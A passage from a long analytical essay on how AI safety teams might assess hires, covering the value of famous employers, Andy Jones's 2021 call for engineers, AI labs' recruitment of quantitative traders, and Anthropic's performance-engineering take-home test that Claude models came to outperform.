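| Passed, without one | 126 | 138 | 120 |
| Share of passes without a famous name | 46% | 46% | 46% |

In the first pool, engineers who have worked at a famous company are twice as likely to pass as those who haven't, so an employer who could interview only a few people would benefit from considering where candidates have worked. In the third pool, engineers with that experience are half as likely to pass as those without it, although the final share is 46 percent in every pool.

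To work out which case applies, we need the mix of the pool. Let N₁ be the number of engineers with a famous name and N₀ the number without, and let p₁ and p₀ be their chances of getting an offer. Then

p₀ / p₁ = (46 / 54) × (N₁ / N₀)

Lerner says about 60 percent of the platform's users work at FAANG or similar companies. If that were the right pool, N₁/N₀ would be at least 1.5, and engineers without a famous employer would be at least 28 percent more likely to get an offer. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people from top companies score higher.

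A more likely explanation is that the 60 percent describes the wrong pool, because it covers everyone who used the platform, including people who only wanted practice. Azoulay and colleagues report that 35 percent of new users in 2019 weren't yet looking for a job, and that the platform's customers in early 2020 didn't include the FAANG companies. An engineer at Google could get interviews without the platform's help and may have had little interest in the employers it offered. Without knowing how many people in each group sought jobs through the programme, we can't tell from the 46 percent whether employer names helped, hurt or made no difference.

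If famous employer names are useful mainly because they correlate with interview skill, they could help predict who reaches the top tenth but add no information about the people selected.

Lerner also says that the engineers without famous names on their résumés performed as well as the others or better, but gives no performance data. They stayed in their jobs 15 percent longer, which might mean that they fitted in well or that they received fewer other offers.

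The programme is better evidence against requiring a famous school or employer. Interviewing only people with a top school or company would have excluded 46 percent of the engineers who got offers, whether or not names predict scores in the wider pool. A safety team that can test 50 applicants therefore has good reason to include some from little-known employers. If it can test only five, it might still count a famous employer slightly in someone's favour, as weak evidence of coding skill.

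## Anthropic's 2021 call for software engineers

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, did much to establish the idea that safety teams should hire strong engineers with no safety record. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, Jones (2021) wrote that anyone who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase, which its maintainers review before accepting) for a major machine learning library should apply to a safety lab straight away. He said that a shortage of great engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic, then less than a year old, more than any shortage of researchers, and that several other safety organisations felt the same.

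### How experiments created the demand

Jones's argument starts with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, which did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. Jones thought it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the problems of dangerous future systems and that solving them there would help later, but didn't claim that GPT-3 itself was dangerous. Safety researchers had mostly had to predict what might go wrong, and now they could run experiments to find out.

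Those experiments needed a lot of custom software, which Jones estimated at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code per project. Few people in AI safety had learned to manage software on that scale because the field's older, more theoretical work hadn't required it, so the labs had to recruit from outside the field.

The move towards experiments had begun before GPT-3. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a 2018 careers guide by an engineer at Google Brain, said that coding experiments and prototypes suited some safety questions better than abstract mathematics, and that some teams wanted more engineers. Jones added that by 2021 even prototypes took serious engineering, and a researcher could no longer get as far with a thousand lines of nested loops.

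This argument assumes that engineers are scarce, so its strength depends on what a team already has. Suppose a team thinks of ten worthwhile experiments a month but can run only four. An engineer who can run two more adds two results a month, while another person with good ideas adds none. If the team could run twelve, the engineer would add nothing and the person with ideas could add two. The same engineer can therefore help one team a lot and another very little. The example somewhat understates the value of research taste, because a team that can run only four of its ten ideas gains a lot from picking the right four. Jones wrote before AI models could produce much of this code, so a team today can't assume it has the shortage Anthropic had in 2021.

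People also tend to notice shortages in their own organisations. Jones built much of Anthropic's early infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) and for sandboxing, which keeps programs isolated from other systems. *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022), from Ought, a nonprofit that was building a software product, extended the claim to product managers, designers and founders. Both may well have been right about their own needs, but neither gives another team much reason to expect the same shortage.

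### The pull-request test

Jones suggested that readers ask whether they could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. Jones also considered it promising if they could reach that level with another month or two of effort. The reasoning was that someone who could make a successful change to PyTorch, a library that many AI researchers use to build and train models, could probably do the same in Anthropic's own code. Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, told a mailing list for women in machine learning that such changes are "what all our research reduces to".

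There were two hard requirements, being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. Jones also listed traits that were common among Anthropic's engineers but optional:

- experience with distributed systems, where many machines work together on one task
- experience with numerical systems, meaning software that does heavy calculation
- caring and thinking a lot about AI safety
- being comfortable reading current machine learning papers
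- expertise in something hard to find, such as security, infrastructure, data or social science

Several of the engineers had only one of these or none.

The list names no employers. The new hire who had most excited Anthropic's staff was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby. A work record could still help an assessor guess who would pass, since a big technology company is a good place to learn about distributed systems and a trading firm may be a good place to learn about numerical ones. But the payments engineer from section one might never have worked on either, and a physics student who maintains a simulation package might know both well.

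An experienced developer who knew almost no machine learning asked how far they were from being useful. Jones replied that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study before machine learning stopped being the main obstacle to getting hired. Without that mathematics, the time needed would be longer and harder to predict. If this is right, a lab does better to select for engineering skill, which takes years to build, and let people learn machine learning afterwards. This reasoning doesn't obviously extend to research taste, because nobody in the discussion estimated how long that takes to learn.

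As a measure of execution skill, the test has advantages over a line on a CV. It concerns a specific task that resembles the job, and an engineer who has had a change accepted can show the code and the reviewers' comments. But Jones asked only whether people *could* write such a change, and their answers may be wrong because of overconfidence or modesty. The evidence that work samples predict performance therefore doesn't apply to the hypothetical version.

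The test also covers only a small part of research taste. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that finding a worthwhile change requires extensive knowledge of a library and its shortcomings, and asked whether this was part of the test. The reader suggested that safety engineers instead publish a difficult toy problem or two, so that people could check their ability without first finding a project. Anthropic's later take-home test for performance engineers is close to that idea, and it is a purer test of execution because the employer chooses the problem. But even when the engineer chooses the bug, everyone can agree on whether the fix works, which is often not true of a safety experiment.

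### Engineers who do research

Jones thought many good engineers were applying for the wrong jobs. They imagined that researchers come up with the interesting prototypes and engineers clean them up, so they applied for research positions, where employers judged them on their weaker skills. Jones said Anthropic made no hard distinction between engineers and researchers. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and testing variants of a model's architecture, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other.

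Anthropic still gives similar advice. On its current hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company tells people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will perform better in the interviews. It adds that they will have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else, and that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author.

So an engineer hired at Anthropic will probably get to do research. Whether that engineer will be good at choosing what to research is less clear, since even a first author may be working on somebody else's question. Studying learning curves takes judgment about which odd results to follow up, but deciding what the team should work on for the next six months takes broader judgment. The advice that engineers avoid the researcher interviews suggests that the difference persists, since they would have no reason to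 avoid them if both kinds of interview measured the same thing.

*AI safety technical research career review* (80,000 Hours, 2023) distinguished more sharply between research leads and contributors. Leads propose projects, manage teams and set direction, while contributors mainly carry out the research. Many contributors to empirical research are engineers. 80,000 Hours thought lead roles were probably higher-impact in general. Jones's case for engineers is much stronger for contributor roles than for lead roles.

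Jones's own career shows how hard it can be to separate the two backgrounds. Jones uses the title "engineer-researcher" and has both built infrastructure and contributed to Anthropic papers on training models with human and AI feedback. But Jones had also done independent research, including a study of how performance grows with scale in small AI systems that play board games. That background is quite different from that of an engineer who has never run a research project.

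### Objections from readers

One reader complained that "great" was too vague to help people decide whether to apply, and that an engineer could be great without being able to change a major machine learning library at short notice. Jones replied that the description was deliberately broad. Several engineers in AI safety had tried to define great software engineering precisely, but felt that they had focused on details and missed the overall quality. They wanted a level of tacit skill, which the pull-request test captured better than any definition.

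That answer is reasonable for someone deciding whether to apply, but it makes Anthropic's experience harder to learn from. If colleagues judge whether an engineer is great after working with them, they may decide that anyone who does badly was never great. The claim that great engineers do well would then be true by definition, and it wouldn't help an assessor choose between applicants from their CVs.

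Jones also liked to ask, "Tell me your thoughts on AI and the future," and a nuanced and well-thought-out response counted as a pass. This question drew the sharpest criticism. A LessWrong reader argued that it would select people who speak well and sound thoughtful, which has little to do with the job. The reader also thought competition would make the problem worse, because other technology companies, with better hiring processes, reject people who talk well but can't code, and those people then apply to safety labs. Publishing the question would also let applicants rehearse their answers.

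Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 400 engineers can code well and half talk well about AI, with no relation between the two. Other companies hire 80 percent of the good coders and 10 percent of the rest, regardless of how they talk about AI. Only 40 of the remaining 220 engineers can code well, so the share of good coders has fallen from 50 percent to 18 percent. The share is the same among those who talk well about AI and those who don't. A lab that relied on the question would mostly hire people who can't code well, but a lab that also tested coding properly would avoid this. It would still reject good coders who don't talk well about AI, and whether that matters depends on whether the answers are evidence of motivation or research taste.

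Jones replied that the question was only for engineers to ask themselves, and declined to discuss Anthropic's interviews, partly because of the reader's point about coaching. This doesn't quite match the post, in which Jones describes asking it of people met "out and about", though an informal chat is different from an interview. Another reader asked whether Anthropic would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem. Jones said yes, but that such an engineer might not want to work there.

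### A shortage with many rejected applicants

Several readers found it hard to believe there was a shortage. Anthropic had rejected one of them for a researcher position five minutes earlier. Another, a self-taught web developer, had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety. The message seemed to be that there was an emergency, but that people couldn't help unless they were in the top 1 percent of programmers and could live near San Francisco.

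Readers also brought up Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that had received 500 applications for a machine learning training programme. Redwood had expanded the programme from 20 places to 30, enough for 6 percent of applicants, and told those it rejected that many of them seemed very promising and competent. These were places on a course rather than jobs, so the figure doesn't contradict Jones, but it suggests that the field had plenty of willing people and too little capacity to train or assess them.

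A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly said that most people at the movement's meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones gave three reasons why labs could still be short of them. Many engineers didn't know that labs wanted them, many lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". Anthropic also wanted people to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco, which Jones admitted lost it some talent.

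These explanations are plausible, but the second doesn't fit well with the post, where experience with numerical and distributed systems was optional. Anthropic may have given that experience more weight in practice than it did in the post, or the high bar for general engineering ability may explain most of the rejections.

Either way, the shortage was of exceptional engineers, and a respectable career wasn't enough to qualify. One reader asked how an "average software engineer with 5+ years experience" could become the kind of engineer Jones wanted. Jones had planned a second post on how to reach the required level, but found the subject much harder than expected. Jones clearly didn't think five years in the industry was enough, which fits the very weak correlation between years of experience and performance in other occupations.

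### What the post can show about performance

Jones had watched Anthropic's engineers at work, so the post is good evidence of what the work involved and what one lab wanted in 2021. Jones was also recruiting and had reason to make the opportunity sound attractive, but exaggerating the demand would have brought Anthropic many applicants it didn't want.

The post is much weaker evidence that engineering ability predicts success. Jones wrote of the people at Anthropic that "every one of them was a great software engineer" before joining AI safety. But this was a hard requirement for getting hired, so Jones would have seen the same thing whether or not engineering ability made people better at the work. The usual correction for range restriction can't be applied, because it divides by the spread in ability among the people hired, which is zero if everyone hired is a great engineer.

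Jones also gives no failure rate. If Anthropic had hired 20 great engineers and 15 had done well, that 75 percent would be impressive only if hires with ordinary engineering skills and good research judgment did well less often. Anthropic hadn't hired a comparison group of that kind.

Anthropic now reports that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined. This supports Jones's view that a lack of such experience needn't keep a good engineer out, at least across the company as a whole, but it doesn't show how well those people performed or how many of them work on safety. The company also says it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it", and advises applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés, which would place them above jobs at companies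 such as Google.

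## AI labs' recruitment of quantitative traders and researchers

By 2025, Anthropic and its rivals were recruiting openly from trading firms. That June, about 150 quant researchers met Anthropic staff at a rooftop bar in Manhattan, where former hedge fund quants encouraged them to apply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Quants Earning Over $300,000 a Year Are Tempted by AI Startups* (2025). Anthropic scheduled a similar "social hour" in London for August.

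OpenAI also hosted more than 20 people from finance at its San Francisco headquarters in May, for what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "party", and invited some of them to interview. It held another event in New York a month later. These details come from a Business Insider report quoted at length in the newsletter AI Street. eFinancialCareers' *7 things HFT quants need to know about OpenAI* also cites Business Insider for offers of $3 million to quants with only a few years' experience.

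Bloomberg's article, available in full on the website Advisor Perspectives, names two people who left the trading firm Jane Street for Anthropic in early 2025, Aron Thomas and Charles Guo. Mike Doonan, a technology recruiter, estimated that requests for people with quantitative finance backgrounds had risen by 40 to 50 percent over the previous 12 to 18 months. This is one recruiter's impression, and he gave no starting figure, so the rise could be from 10 requests to 15. His estimate also covers software companies in general, so it can't show how much of the demand came from AI labs or their safety teams.

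The hiring continued in 2026. eFinancialCareers' *Jeff Bezos' secretive new AI lab likes hiring from hedge funds* (2026) used LinkedIn to estimate that more than 150 people had joined Anthropic or OpenAI from hedge funds and trading firms within a year. McMurray (2026), in *$24bn AI lab co-founded by an ex-Jane Street intern*, also used LinkedIn and estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the two companies' technical staff had worked in finance. Mistral, the largest French AI lab, has hired only a handful of people from the major quant firms, and nearly all of them had only been interns there. This may be due to Mistral's location in Paris rather than a low opinion of quants, since McMurray points out that London and Amsterdam are much bigger centres for electronic trading.

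### Which of the reasons concern safety

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it wanted quants for their "rigorous analytical thinking and empirical research methods". It said these overlapped substantially with the technical challenges of making AI systems "safer and more capable". This is the only reason in Bloomberg's article that mentions safety, and it applies equally to capabilities. Someone who can tell whether a change in training really improved a model can use that skill to make the model more honest or better at writing code. Anthropic's statement is a reasonable argument for hiring quants to do empirical AI research, but it doesn't explain why they would suit safety work specifically.

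The other reasons are mostly commercial. Trading firms compete to reduce latency, the delay before a system responds, and AI companies want their chatbots to answer quickly. Karysca Gill, a recruiter whom deBoer-Jones interviewed in *There's a War for Quant Talent Among AI Firms and Hedge Funds*, recalled Altman's appeal to people who had cut nanoseconds from trading systems. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity were also selling more to financial firms, and a former quant knows what those customers need, though that knowledge has almost nothing to do with safety.

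Low-latency engineering can help a safety team indirectly. If an engineer cuts the time to run each test of a model from 20 hours to five, the team can try four variations in the time one used to take. A monitor that checks a model's answers before users see them also has to be fast. But this is execution skill, and an engineer could do it very well without having any view on whether a test was worth running.

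Gill also mentioned experience with statistics, messy data and high-performance computing, all of which safety experiments need. However, Gill said labs look for publications or deep research from people straight out of a PhD. A few years at a trading firm may therefore not make up for a missing research record as well as the recruitment events suggest.

### Researchers, traders and developers

"Quant" covers several jobs that give people practice at quite different things. At most quant funds, according to DeChesare, researchers read academic work, come up with ideas, build statistical models and test new strategies on past data. Traders implement the researchers' ideas, focus on trading efficiently and also write code. Developers write the software that both groups depend on. Gatheral and Stefanica's *Careers in Financial Engineering* also describes desk quants, who help traders analyse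 more immediate problems.

A lab that wants to reduce latency will probably find people with that skill among developers, while the "empirical research methods" in Anthropic's statement are mainly researchers' skills. A developer and a researcher could work for the same firm and have equally impressive CVs, but a developer who has spent five years speeding up order processing may have had no more practice in choosing research questions than an engineer on a payments system.

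A job title isn't enough to tell which kind of quant an applicant is. Oxford University Careers Service's *Quantitative Finance* warns that the same title often means something completely different at another firm. An episode of Jane Street's podcast, Signals and Threads, says that one person often combines trading, research and software engineering. Asking what the applicant did in a typical month would be more useful.

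### Comparing the two jobs

The last column of this table gives what success as a quant can show about someone, assuming that the success was really theirs.

| Feature | Quantitative trading | Empirical safety work | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy data | Little useful data, and markets that change | More data is often available, but models change | Execution skill |
| Overfitting | Many strategies tried on the same price history | Many methods tried on the same test | Execution skill and some taste |
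| Speed of feedback | Seconds to years | Days for a result, possibly years for its importance | Execution skill |
| Measure of success | Profit | Researchers disagree | Mostly execution skill |
| Secrecy | Methods and results stay inside the firm | Teams publish much of their work | Neither |
| Choice of problem | Depends on the role, within a fixed goal | Depends on the role, and the goal is also open | Taste, if the quant did the choosing |

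Signals and Threads describes machine learning at Jane Street as hard because there is little data, a lot of noise and frequent "regime changes", when the market starts to behave differently. Random noise is easier for a safety team to deal with, because it can usually ask a model another thousand questions to measure how often the model lies. It is harder to know whether those questions resemble the situations that people worry about, and more data of the same kind won't settle that. Safety teams also face a close equivalent of regime changes, because a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

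A quant's experience looks most valuable in dealing with overfitting, which means mistaking a chance pattern in one set of data for something that will last. Suppose a quant tests 100 independent strategies on five years of prices, and all of them are worthless, with yearly returns that average zero in the long run and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each strategy's five-year average has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. The best of 100 such averages is typically about 2.5 standard errors above zero, so the best worthless strategy will seem to have earned about 11 percent a year.

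Safety researchers can make the same mistake. If a team tests 20 lie detectors that guess at random on 100 answers, half of them lies, the best detector will typically get about 59 right. If a researcher reports only that detector, the result looks publishable even though the detector is guessing. A quant who has lost money this way will probably ask how many detectors the team tried and want the best one tested on new answers. Running that check takes execution skill, as well as some taste to drop a favourite idea when it fails.

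Feedback in finance is often much faster than in research. Robert Simon, who runs a master's programme in computational finance at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quirk (2026), in *Where Code Meets Capital*, that people in finance can see within seconds whether something works. That is true of some strategies only. If yearly profit averages μ and has a standard deviation of σ, then the average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. For the profit to stand two standard errors above zero, T has to be at least

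T = (2σ / μ)²

If a strategy's average annual return (μ) equals the standard deviation of its annual returns (σ), it takes four years of results for the average to be two standard errors above zero. A high-frequency strategy, which makes many small trades, might have a μ ten times as large as σ and need only about two weeks. Three profitable years are therefore excellent evidence that the high-frequency strategy works, but rather weak evidence that the other does. An assessor judging a profitable record should ask how often the strategy traded.

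Fast feedback also makes judgment less necessary, since someone who can test 50 ideas in a week doesn't need to be good at guessing which will work. Safety researchers can often get a result in days, but they may wait years to learn whether it mattered. Doing well with fast feedback shows that a person can test ideas quickly and read the results correctly, but it shows little about how they would choose among three six-month projects.

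Quants learn to distrust convenient measures. A researcher at the trading firm Optiver explained that a model can improve on its metric without improving the trading strategy, and that the researcher then has to work with traders and engineers to find out why. Similarly, in safety work, a model can score better on a test of honesty without becoming more honest. Traders eventually see the problem in their profits, but safety researchers often have no such check.

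Quants who move into product work may find another measure of success to replace profit. According to eFinancialCareers' summary of his account, former OpenAI employee Calvin French-Owen said that everything there was measured in "pro subs" (paying professional subscribers to ChatGPT). Subscriber numbers don't help researchers judge whether an experiment on deceptive models was worthwhile.

Secrecy makes an applicant's work in quantitative finance difficult to assess. Nimit Sohani, a former Citadel quant who became an AI researcher, told The Peterman Pod that people in finance are "tight-lipped" even within a firm, so a former colleague willing to give a reference may not know what the applicant did. An assessor may then have only the firm's name to go on, which mainly shows that the applicant passed its selection process. That process can be highly selective, as Citadel reported 108,000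 applicants for its 2025 summer internships. Even a confirmed profit may be partly due to the firm, as the star analysts' results were.

Sohani also said that finding the right problems is 90 percent of the battle in research. Some quants get practice at this. Panchev, a mathematician at the trading firm Susquehanna, told Physics World that quant researchers there have something close to academic freedom in choosing what to work on. Panchev was praising a current employer, but the claim is plausible for researchers, because their job requires them to come up with hypotheses.

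Quantitative researchers may choose which market pattern to investigate, but their firm has already decided that the goal is to make money. Choosing a pattern is a lot like choosing the next experiment in an existing safety agenda, so someone who does the first well has a decent chance of doing the second well. Trading offers no practice at deciding whether a team should study deceptive models or better monitoring, because that decision depends on what one thinks makes AI dangerous.

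### What former quants think of the move

Guo told Bloomberg that AI was going to change many things and that it "seemed pretty important to be involved". Johnny Ho, who worked at Tower Research Capital before co-founding Perplexity, said Perplexity mainly pitched quants on "new and more exciting challenges". These comments help explain why people move, but Guo had been at Anthropic for only a few months and Ho was recruiting. Neither described how well former quants do in AI research.

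Quants' motives for joining AI labs are also harder to judge because they can move without giving up much. Noam Brown, a former quant who does research at OpenAI, said that recruits no longer need to take a pay cut. Non-competition agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a time after they leave, generally don't cover AI labs. eFinancialCareers notes that quants can therefore work at a lab while they wait for such an agreement to expire. Some may plan to return to finance, so a safety team shouldn't assume that a quant who applies has given up much or means to stay.

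Agustin Lebron, a former Jane Street trader who now works at a trading startup, told Bloomberg that labs invite quants to "come and build the machine god", but that many would end up working out how to get people to buy things from ads. Iain Dunning, the head of AI at Hudson River Trading, said in June 2026 that the big labs had "become big tech", as McMurray reports in *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left*. Dunning competes with the labs for staff and had publicly invited their researchers to apply to his firm a year earlier, so he had reason to make the labs sound unappealing.

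Lebron questions which jobs quants will get, without addressing whether they would be good at research. This matters for safety hiring because if most former quants at the labs work on advertising or response times, even a long list of their successes would be little evidence of how they would do on a safety team. It is less of a concern for someone applying to a specific safety post, since the job description specifies the work.

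### Liang Wenfeng on experience

Liang Wenfeng founded both High-Flyer, a Chinese quant fund, and the AI lab DeepSeek. In 于's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview from the month High-Flyer named its new lab, Liang said that hiring experienced people was right for short-term goals. Over the long term, he thought experience mattered less than basic ability, creativity and love of the work. New graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of High-Flyer's core technical jobs.

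He argued that an experienced person will tell you without thinking how something should be done, while an inexperienced one has to keep working at the problem and so finds a solution that fits the current situation. Insurance adjusters seem to have brought similar habits of answering automatically from earlier employers. The argument would also apply to a quant who joined a safety team and treated every question as a forecasting problem.

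Liang gave the example of High-Flyer's two main salespeople, who had no experience of selling funds. One had exported German machinery and the other had written software for a brokerage. They achieved nothing in their first year and began to succeed in the second. High-Flyer was able to wait, and Liang said it set no performance targets and tried not to interfere. A safety nonprofit with 12 months of funding would have run out of money just as such a hire became useful.

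High-Flyer's success can't show that inexperienced people do better, because the firm had few experienced people in its core technical jobs to compare them with. Liang wouldn't call the hiring rule the secret of the firm's success, and said that others had copied its approach to sales and failed. He was talking about trading and building AI models and didn't mention safety research.

DeepSeek's history is as much evidence for hiring quants as for hiring beginners. Liang planned to lend the new lab some of High-Flyer's staff, many of whom had worked on AI from the start. But High-Flyer wasn't a typical trading firm. It had about 10,000 advanced AI chips, although Liang said a few would have been enough for investing alone, and it used them for research unrelated to trading. A quant who worked there in 2022 might have had far more relevant experience than one from a more famous firm.

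More recently, DeepSeek has also looked for experienced people. Chang reports in *DeepSeek's Harness team races to recruit talent in booming AI agent market* that Cui Tianyi, a former Jane Street quant, joined in March 2026 to lead the team that builds software for connecting DeepSeek's models to outside tools. In September, Cui advertised 150 engineering jobs, mainly for people with two to ten years in the industry, as Liu reports in *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. DeepSeek needed the engineers because its existing systems might not cope with rapid growth. This hiring fits Liang's exception for short-term goals.

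Chinese labs ask for less experience than American ones. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that American labs' postings required an average of 5.5 years, compared with 1.6 for Chinese labs. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 among postings that state a figure. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the Chinese government's pressure on universities to find graduates jobs through campus recruitment, so the gap doesn't purely reflect different views about who does the best work.

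### What happened after the hires

We can't tell from recruitment how well quants later performed, only what employers believed about them. The LinkedIn estimates count the people who joined, but don't measure their work, compare them with colleagues from other backgrounds, or separate safety teams from the rest of each company.

Individual departures are the closest thing to outcome data in this coverage. Shiyuan Guo, who is not the Guo from Jane Street, left Citadel Securities for Anthropic in March 2025 and had moved to Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI lab, by the end of the year, according to eFinancialCareers. Being hired by another AI lab suggests, if anything, that the job at Anthropic went well, although leaving within a year could mean the opposite. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* reports that former Google DeepMind scientists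 have moved into finance, joining Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, and that first-year pay across the industry can reach $800,000 for people with machine learning PhDs. Because such offers are available, leaving a lab is poor evidence of having failed there.

Continued hiring is slightly better evidence than the first events were. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had been able to observe some of their 2025 recruits for more than a year, and they would probably have lost interest in trading firms if most had done badly. But a lab would have just as much reason to hire more quants if the first ones had done well at other work, such as halving its response times, rather than at safety research.

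## Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers

Since early 2024, applicants to Anthropic's performance engineering team have completed a take-home coding problem that measures how well they can do part of the job. Tristan Hume, a lead on that team, designed the test and describes its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026).

Performance engineers make AI models run faster on chips. This isn't alignment research, and the test sets a fixed problem with a numerical score, so the results are evidence only about execution skill. They are still useful because Hume has worked with many of the people who took the test and can comment on how well they did afterwards.

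### The task

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus. It was spending much more on chips than before and had too few engineers to use them efficiently. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter, and more promising people replied than the team could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing a test to screen them.

Candidates get a simulator of an imaginary accelerator, a chip built for the heavy arithmetic that AI needs, and a working program that runs on it. The program follows paths through a tree of data and does everything one step at a time. Candidates have to make it finish in fewer of the simulated chip's clock cycles.

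The original chip could save time mainly by splitting work between several cores, applying one instruction to many numbers at once, and running several different instructions in the same cycle. A program that does 8,000 additions at one per cycle would need only 1,000 cycles if each instruction handled eight numbers, and 500 if the chip also ran two such instructions per cycle. Real gains are harder to get, because one step often has to wait for another's result and candidates have to manage the chip's fast memory by hand. The first version included a bug that candidates had to find before they could start.

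Hume wanted the conditions to resemble the job. Candidates had four hours, worked in their own editor with nobody watching, and could use AI tools, which Anthropic normally forbids in take-home tests. They could improve their score in many separate ways, so a candidate who missed one clever idea could still do well. The problem was deep enough that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. An hour-long algorithm interview with a stranger has few of these advantages.

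The test was designed to require no specialist knowledge, because most performance engineers hadn't worked on deep learning at that point and Hume thought that people with good fundamentals could learn the specifics after joining. Jones had taken the same view of engineers in 2021. Not requiring specialist knowledge makes the test a fairer way to compare a software engineer, a quant and a new graduate, although a developer who has spent five years reducing latency in a trading system presumably still has an advantage.

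### Who did well

About 1,000 candidates completed the test in its first year and a half. Dozens of them now work at Anthropic, and they make up most of the performance engineering team.

One person from the Twitter group scored far higher than everyone else. He joined in early February 2024 and immediately began speeding up kernels, the small programs that do a chip's heavy calculation. He also worked around a launch-blocking compiler bug in which some calculations produced numbers too big for 32 bits. Hume cites this as evidence that the test "proved predictive".

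Hume found the test especially valuable for candidates with little experience on their résumés. Several of the team's best performers came straight from undergraduate study, and their scores gave the team enough confidence to hire them. A requirement of five years at a well-known company would have excluded them.

But Hume also reports that early scores on the newest version "correlate well with the caliber of candidates' past work". That seems to support using track records as a predictor and, at first, to conflict with the undergraduates' success.

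Both can be true partly because the calibre of someone's past work is different from its length or the employer's name. An undergraduate who has written a good compiler has excellent past work but almost no employment history. Hume doesn't explain how the team judged calibre, but if somebody looked at what candidates had built, the correlation supports reading their code more than counting their years at Google.

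Even a strong correlation allows many exceptions. Suppose test scores and the quality of people's records both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6. Among 1,000 candidates, about 10 of the 100 highest scorers would come from the half with the weaker records, which is enough to supply several outstanding engineers.

The way the team hired probably made the undergraduates look even better, because someone with a thin CV probably needed an exceptional score to get in. The two remarks also concern different versions of the test, and the newer version had few results when Hume wrote.

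### The missing validity coefficient

Hume doesn't give a correlation between test scores and later performance. Hume cites one top scorer and "several" undergraduates, which could mean three or eight. We also don't know how many high scorers disappointed their managers, or how high scorers compared with the people Anthropic hired through its standard interviews at about the same time.

The correlation between test scores and past work can't fill this gap, because it links one predictor to another. If both reflected, say, how much free time people had for programming, they would correlate whether or not either predicted performance. Hume adds that one of the team's most capable engineers beat every candidate so far on the new version. This is more relevant because it compares a score with known ability at work, but it again involves only one person.

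Anthropic could presumably compare its hires' test scores with their performance reviews, but the result might be misleading. Suppose scores followed a bell curve and Anthropic hired the top 50 of 1,000 candidates. The standard deviation of the hires' scores would be only about 37 percent of that for all candidates. If the test's true validity were 0.33, the average for work samples, the correlation among the hires would be about 0.13. Chance typically moves a correlation in a group of 50 by about 0.14, so Anthropic couldn't distinguish 0.13 from zero. It would need roughly 240 hires for a correlation of 0.13 to be two standard errors above zero.

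Giving the test to engineers the team hired by other means would reduce this problem. Until someone does that, the best reasons to trust the original test are its close resemblance to the job and the impressions of a manager who designed it and had reason to hope it worked.

### How Claude overtook the candidates

Because candidates could use AI, their scores depended partly on how good the AI was. By May 2025, more than half would have done better by handing the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human result on the four-hour test.

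Delegating to AI damages a test well before AI beats the best applicant, because anyone can now get at least the AI's score. Suppose 100 people apply, and everyone who would gain from delegating does so and adds nothing to Claude's answer. If Claude beats 50 of them, those 50 hand in equally good programs, and the test can't separate about a quarter of all pairs of candidates. If Claude beats 95, the test can't separate about 90 percent of pairs. The result is worse if only some people delegate, because a weak engineer who delegates can outscore a better one who doesn't.

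Hume's first solution was to find the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and have candidates start there. The second version had cleaner starting code and new features on the chip. It left out multiple cores, which Claude had already dealt with, and put more weight on clever ideas than on debugging or writing a lot of code. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because finding a four-hour block was delaying applications by weeks. According to documentation on Mintlify, the starting program took 147,734 cycles in the original test and 18,532 in the second.

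The second version lasted several months before an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in under an hour. The model stopped improving at an apparent limit on how fast the chip could move data, where most people also stop. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way past the limit. After two hours it had matched the best result by a person, who had relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.

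The results below come from Hume. The last column shows the second version's 18,532 starting cycles divided by each result. A harness here is software that lets a model keep working on a problem for hours.

| Model and conditions | Cycles | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in a harness | 2,164 | 8.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 1,790 | 10.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in a harness | 1,579 | 11.7 times |
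| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than 2 hours | 1,548 | 12.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in a harness | 1,487 | 12.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 | 13.6 times |

The best human result within two hours was about the same as the 1,790 cycles in the second row. With unlimited time, the best human did substantially better than 1,363 cycles, though Anthropic hasn't published the figure. So the old problem could still identify exceptional engineers if they worked on it for days, but few applicants with jobs will do that for one employer.

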